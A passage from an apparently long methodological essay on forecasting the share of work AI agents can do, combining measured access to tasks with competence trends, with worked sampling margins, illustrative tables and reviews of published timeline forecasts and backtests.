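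Model developers could add data on usage. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles and the tasks in their messages. One of its samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. Similar data could separate adoption from access by showing whether staff use the access they have. But it can't reveal missing permissions, because a message about a payment doesn't show whether the agent could have made the payment.

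No single supplier has all of these fields, so an independent body would have to combine them. Organisations would probably want their names and permission settings kept private, so the published results could be limited to totals for each type of task. Organisations that volunteer may be more open to agents than those that refuse, so the researchers should record how many refused and what kinds of work those organisations do.

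### Detecting change in the panel

With 200 equally weighted tasks and 40% access, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points:

> 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) = 0.068

Halving the margin of error would take 800 tasks. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but one administrator may grant or refuse several permissions at once. If the correlation in access between two tasks at the same firm were 0.3, the margin for 200 tasks would be about 12 points with eight tasks at each of 25 firms, and 8 points with two tasks at each of 100 firms. Sampling more firms with fewer tasks each would therefore give a more precise estimate, although recruiting them would cost more.

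To measure a trend, the panel should recheck the same tasks. Suppose access rises over a year from 80 of 200 tasks (40%) to 92 (46%). If researchers drew a new sample each time, the margin of error for the change would be nearly 10 points, so a 6-point rise could easily be chance. Part of the difference would come from one sample having more tasks that were always easy to reach.

Rechecking the same tasks removes that source of error, because tasks whose access stays the same contribute nothing to the estimated change. If g is the share of tasks that gained access, l is the share that lost it and n is the number of tasks, the margin is:

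> 1.96 × √((g + l − (g − l)²) ÷ n)

Suppose 16 tasks gained access and 4 lost it, so g is 0.08 and l is 0.02. The margin is then 4.3 points, so the rise of 6 points is clearly distinguishable from zero. Separate samples would need about 1,000 tasks each to match that margin. The advantage of rechecking the same tasks depends on access being fairly stable. If permissions changed so often that last year's access did not help predict this year's, rechecking would be no better than drawing new samples. Tasks at the same firm may also change together, which would widen the margin under either method.

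Measuring the same tasks again doesn't improve the estimate of the level of access. If the original 200 tasks happened to be unusually easy to reach, every later estimate is likely to be too high as well, even if the measured change is right.

A completely fixed list would also become outdated as organisations drop some tasks and take on others. Replacing 25 tasks each quarter would renew the whole panel in two years, but only 100 of the original tasks would remain after one year. In the example, the margin for the year's change would widen from 4.3 to 6.1 points, too wide to distinguish a 6-point rise from chance. Replacing 10 each quarter would leave 160 original tasks after a year and a margin of 4.8 points, but renewing the whole panel would take five years. The new tasks would also help detect whether the checks affect access. An administrator who has to report a missing permission every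 quarter may eventually grant it, so higher access among the older tasks than among the new ones would be a warning sign.

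## Projecting both trends and checking the forecast

A panel like this would give a forecaster a starting value for access and, after a few rounds, a trend. Time horizons already supply both for competence. Turning them into a forecast takes six steps:

1. Fix the tasks, their weights, the success standard, the permitted human help and the date. None of these may change until the result is known.
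2. Estimate today's access and competence for each type of task, using the same tasks for both.
3. Project each trend. For competence, add β to the logit of p for every expected doubling of the horizon. For access, choose a curve that can't pass 100%.
4. Multiply access by competence within each task type, weight the results and add them up.
5. Repeat the calculation several thousand times with different plausible inputs, and report the range of results as well as the middle.
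6. Apply the same procedure to past dates and compare its forecasts with what happened.

### The invented workplace a year later

This example uses invented inputs. It assumes that horizons rise eightfold in a year, slightly faster than METR's trend since 2023, and that access to the four types of task rises to 0.95, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.3. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so with β at 0.6 every logit rises by 1.8.

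| Type of task | Access (a) | Success given access (p) | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintenance | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 0.144 → 0.182 |
| Spreadsheet reports | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.93 | 0.105 → 0.210 |
| Customer account changes | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.036 → 0.135 |
| Supplier portals | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.72 | 0.006 → 0.043 |
| Total | | | 0.29 → 0.57 |

Better models alone would raise D by 9 points, to 0.38, and new access alone would raise it by 13 points, to 0.42. Together, the two changes add 28 points, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 6 points come from newly accessible tasks that only the new model can complete. In customer account changes, for example, agents gain access to another 30% of the tasks. The old model would complete 60% of those, and the new one completes 90%.

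Because of this interaction, the amount of growth due to access depends on which change comes first. Access adds 13 points if it comes before the new model and 19 if it comes after.

If access stays fixed, D cannot exceed 0.41, the average share of work that agents can reach. A second eightfold rise in the horizon would raise D only from 0.38 to 0.40. If competence stays fixed instead, D cannot exceed 0.61.

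In this workplace, the result is also more sensitive to access, the input with the least data, than to models. D would be 0.51 with half as many doublings and 0.48 with half the projected rise in access. A delay in adopting new models lowers D less. An office that runs models released four months earlier misses one doubling, and its D is 0.54.

### Which curve access follows

The year's access figures were simply assumed. A forecaster with measurements would fit a curve to them, and the choice of curve matters more than the fit. Suppose that five quarterly samples of 200 tasks put access at 10%, 11%, 14%, 18% and 20%. Four quite different curves pass close to all five points:

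| Illustrative curve | Largest miss in year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 | End of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 1.2 points | 40% | 80% | Over 100% |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% | 1.0 points | 36% | 56% | 74% |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 40% | 1.2 points | 30% | 36% | 39% |
| One step, from 12% to 19% | 2.3 points | 19% | 19% | 19% |

A logistic curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at its ceiling. The step curve stays flat until someone makes another decision about permissions. Each sample has a margin of error of four to six points, so the data can't rule out any of the four curves. Yet by the end of year 3, their forecasts differ by as much as 61 points.

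Benchmark forecasters have the same difficulty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale by fitting an S-shaped curve to each. They suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores were still on the flat early part of the curve. The ceiling is also hard to estimate while scores are well below it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks whose maximum score is unknown. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and changing it by 0.25 shifted the forecast date for agents reaching 1.5 by around half a year.

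Other evidence can narrow the choice of curve for access. If the panel rechecks the same tasks, it will show whether the gains came from one decision at one firm or from decisions at many firms at different times. Access at a single office usually changes in steps, because an administrator either grants a permission or doesn't. Averaged over hundreds of offices that decide at different dates, those steps approximate a logistic curve. A forecast for one firm should therefore start from the administrator's plans, while a forecast for an economy can reasonably use the logistic curve.

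The choice of ceiling needs its own justification. If a firm's auditors forbid agents to release payments and payments are 15% of the work, the ceiling is 85% until the auditors lift the rule. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead describes a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks automated with a ceiling above 100%, so that the share reaches 100% at a definite date. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which the project's forecasters consider unrealistic. That reasoning suits technical ability but is less convincing for permissions, since a rule against automated payments can survive any improvement in models.

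### When one trend affects the other

Progress in models can also affect the trend in tools, though the projection has so far treated the two separately. Better models help developers write connectors, as the growing share of AI-assisted MCP servers suggests, and managers may be more willing to grant these models wider permissions.

Better models also need fewer connectors because they can do more through an ordinary browser, so the number of published tools could stop growing while access continues to rise. The forecast should therefore project measured access and use tool counts only as a supporting indicator.

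The dependence between the model and tool trends can also be negative. If a very capable agent caused an expensive accident, firms might withdraw write permissions from all agents just as models improved.

A simple way to allow for these effects is to add one term to the access projection:

> logit a = logit a₀ + r + c(m − m₀)

Here a₀ is access today, r is the expected rise in its log-odds over the year, m is the number of doublings that occur, and m₀ is the number expected. The coupling c is the change in the log-odds of access for each doubling above or below m₀. The term uses the difference m − m₀ because a past access trend already includes the effect of model progress at its past pace. Adding the full effect of model progress would count that part twice.

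The next table applies this to the invented workplace. Slow progress means two doublings and fast progress means four, about what METR's longest and shortest doubling times imply. With c at 0.5, one extra doubling raises access from 50% to 62%.

| Model progress over the year | No coupling (c = 0) | Positive coupling (c = 0.5) | Negative coupling (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 2 doublings | 54% | 46% | 61% |
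| Central, 3 doublings | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Fast, 4 doublings | 59% | 67% | 51% |

The pace of model progress moves D by 21 points under positive coupling but by only six under independence, so a forecaster who assumed independence would conclude that the pace hardly matters. With negative coupling, faster progress leaves agents able to do less of the work, because lost permissions outweigh the gain in competence. Nobody has measured c, and the case studies of deployed agents don't show whether it is positive or negative for high-stakes work. A positive value seems more likely for routine office tasks, where mistakes do little harm and trust grows with use.

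A similar error can occur between rows. All four success rates come from the same horizon trend, so if that trend is slower than expected, all four will be too high. Halving the number of doublings lowers D by 5.8 points. If the forecaster treated the four errors as unrelated, they would partly cancel, and their typical combined effect would be only 3.0 points. Each run of the simulation in step 5 should therefore draw one doubling time and apply it to every row. If p comes from a measured horizon rather than from direct tests, the starting horizon also needs a range. METR puts its usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent models. At this slope, a factor of two is 0.6 in log-odds.

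### A precedent for the competence half

The closest published precedent covers only benchmark performance. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting how well the best available model will do on a benchmark. Two predicted the score directly from an input, either the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first fitted a straight line from the input to a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score.

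They tried two measures of ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for leading models, in percentage points:

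| Route to the score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasting from the release date worked better with a measure of ability as an intermediate step. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo ratings as that measure, although they came second, because they are public for almost all leading models.

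The backtest is weaker support than it looks. Some test windows covered only two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Its six benchmarks also consist mainly of questions and short exercises, so it didn't test whether the method can predict agents' performance on long tasks with tools, which is what the researchers went on to forecast.

The agent forecasts used results from 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Every model had the same simple scaffold, with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The difference is 1.2 in log-odds, the same as two doublings of the horizon at a β of 0.6.

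Because of this difference, the researchers published two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of reaching 90%, low | Date of reaching 90%, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
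| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The choice of scaffold data changed the forecast date for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified by 22 months. The forecast RE-Bench score was 0.73 for January 2026 and reached 1, human expert level, around December 2026. The 95% interval for the date of reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

A leaderboard entry can test only the high forecast, so grading the low forecasts strictly would require running the same scaffold on models available in January 2026. METR's study of maintainers' reviews allows a rough check. The newest model in the study, from September 2025, had an automatic pass rate of roughly 66%, which was already above the low forecast of 54% for January 2026 and well below the high forecast of 87%. The study used a different scaffold and covered only part of the benchmark, so this suggests that the low forecast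 was too cautious but doesn't establish by how much.

Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low because they fitted almost all their curves to models that came before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend from data up to September 2024, they also slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, so the error should usually be smaller.

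Ho and colleagues also forecast horizons in two steps, extending the trend in their general ability score and then converting the result into human time. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Across that range, with β at 0.6, an agent's success rate on a one-week task would be between 0.70 and 0.95. The 95% interval covers uncertainty in the trend but not the possibility that very long tasks differ from anything yet tested.

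A trend line should use results from a single scaffold, so the low-elicitation results are the better basis for the competence half of a combined forecast. Pimpale and colleagues gave every model the same tools, so their method does not account for access.

### Adding up gaps in months

A forecaster can estimate how long real performance will take to catch up with benchmark performance, rather than correcting the benchmark forecast downward. Lifland and Jurkovic did this for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They were forecasting when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

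The method started with a forecast of when agents would reach 1.5 on RE-Bench. Seven gaps separated that point from a superhuman coder, each ending in a milestone strictly harder than the one before. Forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. A simulation sampled a duration for each gap and added the durations up, then adjusted the total for AI speeding up its own development and for the lead of companies' internal models over public ones. The sampled durations were positively correlated, because if one gap proves difficult, the others probably will too.

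| Gap | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The estimates are medians, and the last column combines those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. The estimates for the horizon, where data exist, are close together. The other six add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch. Medians of skewed estimates don't add exactly, but the sums show that the forecasters disagreed mainly about the gaps that nobody had measured.

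One of the better-supported estimates starts from METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, Jurkovic found that the best success rate on the messier half in February 2025 had been reached on the tidier half 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. With a doubling every 131 days and β at 0.6, these lags correspond to corrections (δ) of −2.1 and −1.0. The −1.0 happens to equal the δ from METR's maintainer study.

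Gaps in months and corrections in log-odds can thus express the same evidence, but they suit different questions. Adding up the gaps is reasonable for forecasting a superhuman coder, which has to clear every milestone. A correction within each row works better for deployed capability, because that grows as soon as agents can complete any one type of task. The gap method also has no separate term for access, which matters more for an office that depends on other firms' portals than for a company that controls its own systems.

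The AI Futures Project later stopped listing the seven gaps separately. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's trend to a guessed horizon at which a company could replace its whole coding staff with AI. That one guess has to account for all seven gaps. The forecast also depends heavily on the assumed curve. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, steady exponential growth put full automation of coding in 2034, five years later than a curve whose doublings get progressively easier.

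That version put the group's median three to five years later than in *AI 2027*, mostly because of changes to the formula. The group had found a bug in how it calculated the speed-up from AI research, and an unnoticed assumption that software progress never gets harder. It reports that these and other improvements to the method changed its views more than the new evidence did. Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November 2026, the project's latest update was subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

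The range from a single simulation can't include errors like these, because every run uses the same formula. A forecaster can get some idea of their size by running several reasonable formulas, including, in this case, the logistic curves with different ceilings and both signs of coupling.

In August 2026 the group added a measure closer to actual use, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at full automation. These estimates put full automation about 21 months away, but the starting value is very uncertain. Starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives 13 months, and starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as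 roughly a lower bound, gives 44 months.

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, because the same person chose the inputs to all three. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

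### What a combined forecast has to beat

A more realistic formula can still predict worse if it has more parts, because each part adds its own error. A combined forecast should therefore have to predict better than two simpler ones. The model-only forecast projects competence and holds access at its current level. The simple extrapolation uses neither trend and assumes that the log-odds of D will change by the same amount as last year.

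Suppose that the invented workplace's D was 20% a year ago and is 29% now. The simple extrapolation then predicts 40% for next year. The table compares the three forecasts under two possible results:

| Illustrative forecast | Prediction | Error if D turns out to be 45% | Error if D turns out to be 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 57% | 12 points too high | 5 points too high |
| Model-only | 38% | 7 points too low | 14 points too low |
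| Simple extrapolation | 40% | 5 points too low | 12 points too low |

If D reaches 45%, the combined forecast is the least accurate, even though access grew. Its access projection was so far off that leaving access out would have given a smaller error.

One year of results is weak evidence for or against the combined forecast. If it were no better than the simple extrapolation, it would still be more accurate four periods in a row about 6% of the time and five in a row about 3%. The periods also have to be separate, since four forecasts made a quarter apart, each looking a year ahead, mostly cover the same events. Results for different task types don't count as extra periods, because their errors share causes.

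At each past date, the test may use only what forecasters could have known then. This rules out fitting the trend to METR's later revisions of its horizon estimates. Later revisions can alter a result, as the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* shows. The group estimates that progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But progress looks much slower on one measure, AI's effect on software research, partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of that effect at the scenario's starting date.

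The main obstacle to backtesting the full formula is that nobody recorded which tasks agents could reach in 2024 or 2025, and old tool counts don't show which permissions agents had. Researchers can already backtest the competence half of the formula on past models. To test the full formula, they would have to publish all three forecasts now, keep the inputs, and wait for the panel's results.

Forecasters should score access and competence separately, as well as their product, D. If a forecast puts access at 0.5 and the success rate at 0.9, and the real values are 0.75 and 0.6, D is 0.45 in both cases. The forecast of D would be exactly right, but both inputs would be wrong, and next year's forecast would start from those wrong values.

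### Signs of failure

Some problems show up before enough periods have passed for a verdict:

| Sign | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Success on reachable tasks is as forecast, but D falls short | Access is growing more slowly than projected | Refit the access curve and reconsider its ceiling |
| Agents succeed less often on newly reachable tasks than on older ones | The remaining work is harder | Give the new tasks their own row |
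| Access jumps in one quarter at many firms | A major product or a shared rule changed | Replace the smooth curve with dated steps |
| Tool counts rise while measured access stays flat | New tools duplicate old ones or lack permission | Stop using the count as an input |
| Small changes to the formula move the forecast more than a year of data | The structure is uncertain | Report results from several formulas |
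| Results keep falling outside the stated range | The range is too narrow, often because it assumes independence | Add shared causes and widen it |

For the last sign, a forecaster can decide in advance how many misses are too many. If the 80% ranges are accurate and the periods are independent, at least two of four results will fall outside their ranges about 18% of the time, and at least three will about 3% of the time. Two misses are therefore a reason to look more closely, and three are a good reason to change the forecast.

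Forecasters need similar patience with apparent changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tested an automatic detector on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. If progress really accelerated in one period out of ten and the detector never missed it, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine. A forecaster who shortened the doubling time after every alarm would usually be reacting to noise, so forecasters should first check an alarm against other benchmarks and the latest panel results.
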